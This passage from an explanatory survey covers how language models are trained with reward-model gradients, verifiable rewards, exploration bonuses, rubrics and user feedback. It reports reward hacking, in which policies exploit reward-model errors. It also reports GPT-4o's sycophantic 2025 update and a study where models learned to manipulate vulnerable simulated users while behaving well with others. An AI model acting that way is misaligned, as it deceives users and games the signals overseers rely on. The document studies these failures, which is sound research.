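Both methods use the gradient to make suggestions, then score the actual text before accepting any of them. A misleading gradient therefore wastes some computation but doesn't directly change the result. GRADE, by contrast, uses the gradient to update the policy.

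### Dividing one verdict among the tokens

Another weakness of policy gradients is that a single score doesn't show which part of a long response was good. The reward model's gradient can help with this too. *Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem for open-ended tasks, such as medical questions, where a language model judges the responses. The judge reads a response and a criterion, and outputs "True" if the response meets the criterion and "False" if not.

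One backward pass gives the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to each token's embedding. The dot product of a token's gradient and its embedding, b, estimates how much the token contributed to the verdict. A softmax turns these values into shares of the reward. If three tokens have b values of 2, 1 and 0, and the softmax temperature is 1, they receive 67%, 24% and 9% of the reward. Training then continues with a version of GRPO in which each token's advantage depends on its own reward and the rewards of later tokens.

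This approach still trains the policy with the score-function estimator, without sending a gradient through the sampled text. It uses the slope only to determine how to divide the score.

Grad2Reward raised the score of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, from 32.2 to 44.5, compared with 39.5 for ordinary GRPO. It matched GRPO's score in a little over half as many steps. The judge was a frozen copy of the untrained policy, and replacing it with a 30-billion-parameter model raised the result only to 45.9. Separate, larger models graded the final answers, so the gains don't just reflect a better fit to the judge's scoring.

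The gradient's direction mattered. When Zhang and colleagues divided the reward among tokens according to the size of each token's gradient, ignoring its direction, the HealthBench score was 38.7 or 38.0, depending on how they measured size. They present this as an improvement on GRPO, but the row labelled GRPO in that comparison repeats the untrained model's scores. Both versions scored slightly below the actual GRPO result of 39.5. Giving each token its own reward is therefore not enough to improve results, and dividing the reward poorly can make them worse.

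The method also has a theoretical gap. Ordinary policy gradients can ignore the rewards of earlier tokens because later tokens can't change them, but here they can, because the judge reads the whole response before the program divides the reward. If the last sentence changes the verdict from "False" to "True", it creates the entire reward but gets credit only for its own share. When the verdict is "False", every token gets zero for that criterion, so the method can't identify the sentence that caused the failure unless developers list the mistake as a separate criterion with a negative weight.

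### Whether the slope makes errors easier to exploit

A method that increases the reward faster will also reach the reward model's errors sooner. Pathwise gradients may also steer the optimiser towards those errors, because they are largest where the reward is steepest, and Ackermann and colleagues argued that sharp peaks in the reward are a sign of error. Soft embeddings add another danger, because they let the optimiser exploit scores for inputs that aren't text.

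Image experiments show that training with the reward model's gradient can go wrong quickly. Clark and colleagues saw pictures improve at first and then collapse into near-copies of one another with high scores. However, Prabhudesai and colleagues avoided this collapse by sending the gradient back a random number of steps, and people preferred their images to those from reinforcement learning.

For text, the clearest evidence comes from EntRGi. As Tejaswi and colleagues took more gradient steps before each batch of tokens, the outside judge's scores first improved, then collapsed beyond four steps. On RewardBench 2, the reward model's own score was still roughly rising at five steps. Even at the recommended three steps, EntRGi raised the reward on RM-Bench from 5.11 to 5.70, while the judge's score barely changed, going from 4.02 to 4.04.

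Lin and Zhang report the opposite pattern. On MMLU-Pro questions, best-of-n sampling eventually became less accurate as n grew, even though the rewards kept rising. GGRO's accuracy kept improving as it used more computing time. However, GGRO chose among at most eight candidates for each segment, while best-of-n sampling chose among up to 48 whole answers. Choosing from fewer candidates itself protects against over-optimisation, so the result doesn't show that gradients are safer.

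A fair test would train one policy with the reward model's gradient and another with only its score, stop both at the same reward, and have people or a gold model compare their answers. No one has yet published such a test for reward gradients in text, so the collapse beyond four steps could mean that a policy trained with the gradient exploits worse errors in the reward model, or only that it exploits the usual ones sooner.

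Clark and colleagues see the speed as partly an advantage, because a method that quickly exposes a reward model's faults helps developers fix them.

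## 2024 to 2026: rewards that can be checked and environments that respond

Whether a policy learns from a reward model's score or its gradient, it is optimizing the output of a network fitted to people's opinions. In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI and Tesla researcher, argued in *RLHF is just barely RL* that this makes preference fine-tuning much weaker than the reinforcement learning used to master board games. Within six months, two developers had published methods for training language models with rewards from a program that checks whether the answer is right instead.

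### AlphaGo trained on opinions

AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, played games, learned from who won, and eventually beat the best human players. Karpathy imagined training it like a chatbot. People would pick which of two board positions they liked better. From perhaps 100,000 such choices, a reward model would learn to imitate their taste, which Karpathy called a "vibe check". AlphaGo would then learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly.

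He expected this to fail because people's impressions of a position can be a poor guide to who will win. Worse, the program would soon find odd positions that the reward model overrates by accident. Similarly, a chatbot's reward model can give an excellent score to a reply like "The the the the the the". Developers can add such replies to the reward model's training data, but the policy then finds others, so they have to stop training the policy after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

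The thought experiment changes only the reward. Both versions of AlphaGo have a full environment, with a board that changes and an opponent who replies. Christiano and colleagues' Atari agents also learned from human opinions inside a working game, and they made real progress on most games. So opinions can probably teach a program to play decently. Karpathy's argument is more convincing for superhuman play, because labellers can't reliably rank positions they don't understand.

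He still thought preference training was worthwhile, mainly because people find it easier to pick the best of several poems about paperclips than to write one. (Swamy and colleagues later made a similar argument about neural networks.) But he saw no convincing large-scale example of "actual" reinforcement learning on open-ended language tasks, because nobody knew how to compute an objective reward for summarising an article or telling a joke.

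### A program in place of the reward model

For some tasks, an objective reward is easy to compute. In November 2024, *Tulu 3* introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. The method keeps the usual RLHF objective but replaces the reward model with a function that returns a fixed positive reward if the response is verifiably correct and 0 otherwise. It suits mathematics problems with known answers and instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit. Researchers had already trained on computed rewards, including BLEU scores in 2015 and programming tests in 2024. *Tulu 3* made training on such rewards a standard stage in building a general-purpose assistant.

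In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek applied GRPO directly to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, without first fine-tuning it on example answers. One reward was for correctness, which a program checked by comparing final answers to mathematics problems with known answers and running code against test cases. A second reward, with equal weight, encouraged the model to put its reasoning between set markers, but neither reward depended on the content of that reasoning.

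The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained for 10,400 steps, each with 16 responses to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million responses in all. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses grew much longer and began to include checks of its own work and alternative approaches.

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies learn to exploit them in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of compute. A later training stage provides a rough test of Karpathy's claim about how long each kind of training can last. That stage ran for 1,700 steps, but DeepSeek used preference-based rewards only in the last 400, because longer use could lead the policy to exploit the reward model. The policy was also only weakly anchored to the starting model, because the KL penalty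 had a coefficient of 0.001 and the current policy became the new reference model every 400 steps.

A checker tests only what it was programmed to test. R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which did not affect whether the final answer matched. DeepSeek later added a reward for keeping to one language, which made the text easier to read but slightly lowered performance. A checker that compares only final answers can also reward faulty reasoning that reaches the correct number.

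### What the checker leaves unchanged

A test result is not differentiable, so training still relies on the score-function estimator, and the policy still has to find a correct answer by chance before training can reinforce it. R1-Zero had a good chance of finding one. If each attempt at a problem has a 15.6% chance of success, 93% of groups of 16 attempts will contain at least one correct answer. If the chance is one in a thousand, fewer than 2% will. DeepSeek attributes the result partly to pretraining on a lot of mathematics and code, which gave the model plausible solutions to choose from.

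Nor does a checker turn the problem into a longer game. It is the same contextual bandit as before, with a more reliable payout.

### When the world sends something back

When a model uses tools, its next step can depend on what an earlier tool call returned. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model sees the task and everything that has happened so far, then either calls a tool or gives a final answer. The paper gives the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. Unless the model already knows the director's name, it can't write its second query until a search for the film returns the name.

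*Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) uses the same kind of loop, with a reward at the end for a correct answer. The transition rule is no longer trivial because some of the text comes from outside the model, so the task is much more like the thermostat's.

The score-function estimator handles this without modification. Let a_t be the model's action at step t, s_t everything it has seen so far, and o_t what the tool returns. The log-probability of the whole episode is:

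log P = Σ log π(a_t | s_t) + Σ log P(o_t | s_t, a_t)

Only the first sum depends on the policy's parameters. The second describes the search engine or the computer running the code, so its gradient with respect to those parameters is zero. The training program can therefore multiply the gradient of the first sum by the reward, without a model of how the tool works. A pathwise gradient would require differentiating through the search engine.

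This kind of training works even for very small models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to use a search tool, and it far outperformed its untrained version across seven benchmarks. Software engineering tasks take much longer to evaluate, so the DeepSeek team had not applied reinforcement learning to them extensively by 2025, and R1 was only slightly better at them than DeepSeek's previous model.

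Karpathy also came to favour environments, where a model can act and see the consequences, according to The Decoder's *AI researcher Andrej Karpathy says he's "bearish on reinforcement learning"*. He thought the main difficulty would be building enough varied, high-quality ones. He remained sceptical of reward functions, which he considered easy to game.

### Reliability or new abilities

AlphaGo found moves that surprised experts. Researchers disagree about whether language models trained on checkable rewards find anything new. Most of the evidence uses *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

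Suppose a starting model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and never solves the second.

| | First problem | Second problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Training has more than doubled the score for a single attempt but halved the number of problems within reach.

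Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that trained models beat their starting models at small k in mathematics, programming and problems with images, but the starting models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter starting model led its trained version by about 9 points at k = 128. In a separate run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell. Six algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO, gave similar results.

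Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On a set of school mathematics problems, the starting model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hard problems it answered correctly, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a random program almost never passes a full set of tests.

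The starting model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that training mostly raised the probability of solutions the model could already produce. By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions from the stronger DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every k.

One of their minor findings was that adding a small KL penalty left single-attempt accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This runs against an earlier argument from Stiennon and colleagues, who valued the penalty partly for keeping the policy exploring.

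These results don't establish an absolute limit. A language model gives at least a tiny probability to almost any text, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually solve almost any problem. In practice, attempts are limited, so training that raises the success rate on a problem from one in 10,000 to one in two is useful, even if the starting model could theoretically have solved the problem.

### Longer runs and earlier starts

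Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would change the result. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles. It reported that the trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The gains were largest where the starting model was weakest, and on some mathematics tests the range of problems the model could solve grew little or not at all.

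Results from 2026 are mixed. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8% after it had seemed to level off. But in another test, the starting model, given 64 attempts, could already solve all 29 problems that a trained model had newly got right. The starting model solved these school mathematics problems 23.5% of the time on a single attempt, so they were unlikely to reveal a new ability.

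*What Broke & Why* (2026) makes the broadest claim, that such training "does not expand" what a model can do. After training, a 14-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The test had 30 problems, so the fall means the model solved 19 instead of 20, which is far too small a difference to support a general conclusion. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that pass@256 did not fall in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on arithmetic, although the model's internal representations did not change.

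The stage at which reinforcement learning starts may matter. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied it to checkpoints saved before pretraining finished. When supervised fine-tuning came first, reinforcement learning mostly made the model more reliable. Without fine-tuning, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, leaving less to discover. This is consistent with the earlier cases in which a supervised start rescued training, because those models almost never produced a good response without one.

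### A few words that change the answer

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026, *What RL Brings to Reasoning*) looked for the source of the improvement inside individual responses. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 120 AIME problems. The untrained model wrote each solution, but wherever its most probable next token differed from the trained model's, they inserted the trained model's choice.

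| Who chooses the tokens | Problems solved in one attempt |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 10.0% |
| Untrained model, forced to start with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Untrained model, with the trained model's choice at about 4% of positions | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

Those few substitutions recovered about 90% of the gain. The untrained model continued from each inserted word, so the substitutions also had a large effect on the text that followed. The model's solutions nearly doubled in length, from about 3,200 to 6,200 tokens.

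People often describe this kind of training as "sharpening", or making likely answers more likely. Zhang and colleagues tested a literal version by sampling from the untrained model's probabilities raised to the fourth power. This helped on an easier benchmark but gave no consistent gain on AIME problems. Training therefore did more than exaggerate differences in the model's existing probabilities, even if the untrained model could already produce the solutions that training made more likely.

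The mixed method also solved 67.5% of problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Higher accuracy therefore does not require losing all of the variety that training removes. The method has to run both models at every token, so it is more useful for diagnosing this loss than for answering questions.

### Paying the policy to be different

If training loses variety, one remedy is to reward it. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, add a novelty bonus to the reward for a correct answer. They average the language model's internal representation over a response to get a list of numbers, h. For a group of responses to one question, the bonus is:

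bonus = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

The matrix Σ records which directions the group's responses cover, much like the matrix in DEPO. Suppose seven of eight responses use the same method and the eighth uses an unrelated one. If each list has length 1 and Σ starts at 1 in every direction, each of the seven gets a bonus of 1/8 and the eighth gets 1/2.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model, this method did as well on AIME 2024 in 80 attempts as ordinary GRPO did in 256, and it prevented the usual loss of variety at large k. It also made responses less probable under the starting model, while ordinary training made them more probable. A simpler method, which gives extra reward to unlikely correct answers, did slightly better on AIME up to about 64 attempts and worse beyond that.

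The bonus also breaks ties when every answer in a group is wrong, so the gradient is no longer zero. But the policy is then pushed towards different answers, which may be no closer to the right one. The bonus also depends on the quality of the model's representations. When Tuyls and colleagues used the same measure to choose varied answers from a fixed model, strong models benefited and some weak ones did worse.

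*Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) uses a separate policy for exploration, which can pursue novelty aggressively because nobody will deploy it. Only its filtered solutions reach the model that developers want to improve.

Another approach is to give the model solutions from an outside source. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled 256 answers to each training problem to find problems at the edge of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, a teacher supplied worked solutions to only 20 of these problems, and ordinary GRPO followed. Across five models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while GRPO alone lowered it by 0.5 points. Reinforcement learning may have been needed for the models to use the new methods reliably, but the teacher supplied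 information that the policy's own samples did not contain. This is consistent with what Yue and colleagues found when a model imitated a stronger one.

### Evidence from agents that search

An environment might also supply the missing information. Zhai and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model and a search tool. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning and another to imitate expert searches, both on the same 200 questions. Each model then had 64 attempts at every test problem, with up to five rounds of searching.

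| Test, 100 problems each | Untrained | Imitation | Reinforcement learning | Newly solved after reinforcement learning | No longer solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 | 3 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 | 1 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 | 1 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning enlarges what an agent can do when one search depends on another, but their numbers are too small to support this. If training made no difference, a split at least as uneven as five to one would occur by chance about 22% of the time. In the mathematics row, three problems moved in each direction even without training on mathematics.

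The comparison with imitation is stronger. On the dependent searches, reinforcement learning solved nine problems that imitation did not, and the reverse was true of only one. The paper's analysis also found that the agent improved mostly in how it used the retrieved text, rather than in what it searched for. So the environment made these questions answerable, but training may have taught the agent to read more carefully rather than to search in new ways.

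### Advice, style and other tasks without a checker

A program can't check whether advice is wise or a joke is funny. For such tasks, DeepSeek-R1's developers went back to reward models. They trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe.

For the helpfulness data, another DeepSeek model, rather than a person, chose between the responses. It judged each pair four times, with the order randomised, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear average difference. They also balanced the lengths of chosen and rejected responses so that the reward model would not learn to prefer longer ones.

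In the final stage of training, which used these reward models alongside checkable rewards, the Arena-Hard score rose from 75.6 to 92.3, while AIME accuracy barely changed, from 78.1% to 79.8%. The Arena-Hard gain may somewhat overstate the improvement in chat. The developers collected the preferences with Arena-Hard's own prompt format, so the reward model may have learned the standards of the benchmark's judge particularly well.

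A *rubric* is an explicit list of criteria for judging responses to a prompt. A person or another language model writes the list, and a judge model decides whether a response meets each criterion. A rubric for explaining to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue might award 5 points for saying that air scatters blue light more than red and 3 points for using familiar words, and subtract 4 for claiming that the sky reflects the sea. An accurate but technical answer would earn 5 of the 8 points. An answer in familiar words that included both the right explanation and the false claim would earn 4.

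HealthBench, the set of medical conversations used in the 2026 Grad2Reward experiments, grades responses against criteria written by physicians. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rubrics as Rewards* that training on such criteria could work better than asking a judge for one overall rating.

Rubrics are easier to inspect than reward models, so a developer who sees the policy earning points for the wrong thing can rewrite the criterion. But rubrics cover only what their writers thought of. If no criterion mentions jokes, a funny explanation earns no more than a dull one, although a ten-year-old might remember it better. The judge is also a neural network, and a policy can learn which phrases lead it to mark a criterion as met.

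### Users as an environment

People respond to a chatbot by asking follow-up questions, complaining, leaving, or clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. Unlike labels in an old dataset, these reactions concern what the current model has just written. They make a deployed product a partial environment, though developers see only some of the consequences.

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

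In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small trial suggested that users liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish an experiment separating the effect of the click-based reward from that of the other changes.

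This failure differs from that of the eBay star ratings, which carried almost no information about the translation. The thumbs-up clicks probably did measure whether people enjoyed the answer at the time. But an environment that responds doesn't help if the reward misses the part of the response that matters, which here was whether the advice would still seem good a month later.

Users also change in response to what they read. Flattery can make someone more confident in a bad plan and more likely to approve of the next answer that supports it. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the model learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with the rest. Because so few users were affected,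 the manipulation would barely change an average satisfaction score.

### Simulating the missing reply

Simulated users can also supply what single-turn training leaves out, such as the user's answer when the model asks what the child already knows about light. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) used a language model to play the user and continue the conversation for several turns after each candidate reply. They based the reply's reward on how the conversation turned out, so a useful question could be rewarded more than a premature answer.

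Testing on real people matters because a policy could learn behaviour that works only on the simulator. In a study with 201 participants, satisfaction was 17.6% higher than with the comparison model, and participants spent 10.4% less time.

Like a reward model, a simulated user is a learned approximation of people, so a policy that finds a new way to get approving replies from it may have found only a flaw in the simulation. Tool-use tasks can limit this problem by checking the outcome separately. The benchmark τ-bench, for example, has a language model play a customer who wants to change an order or a booking, then compares the final state of the company's database with the correct one. A policy that convinces the customer that the booking has changed gets no credit if the database entry is still wrong.
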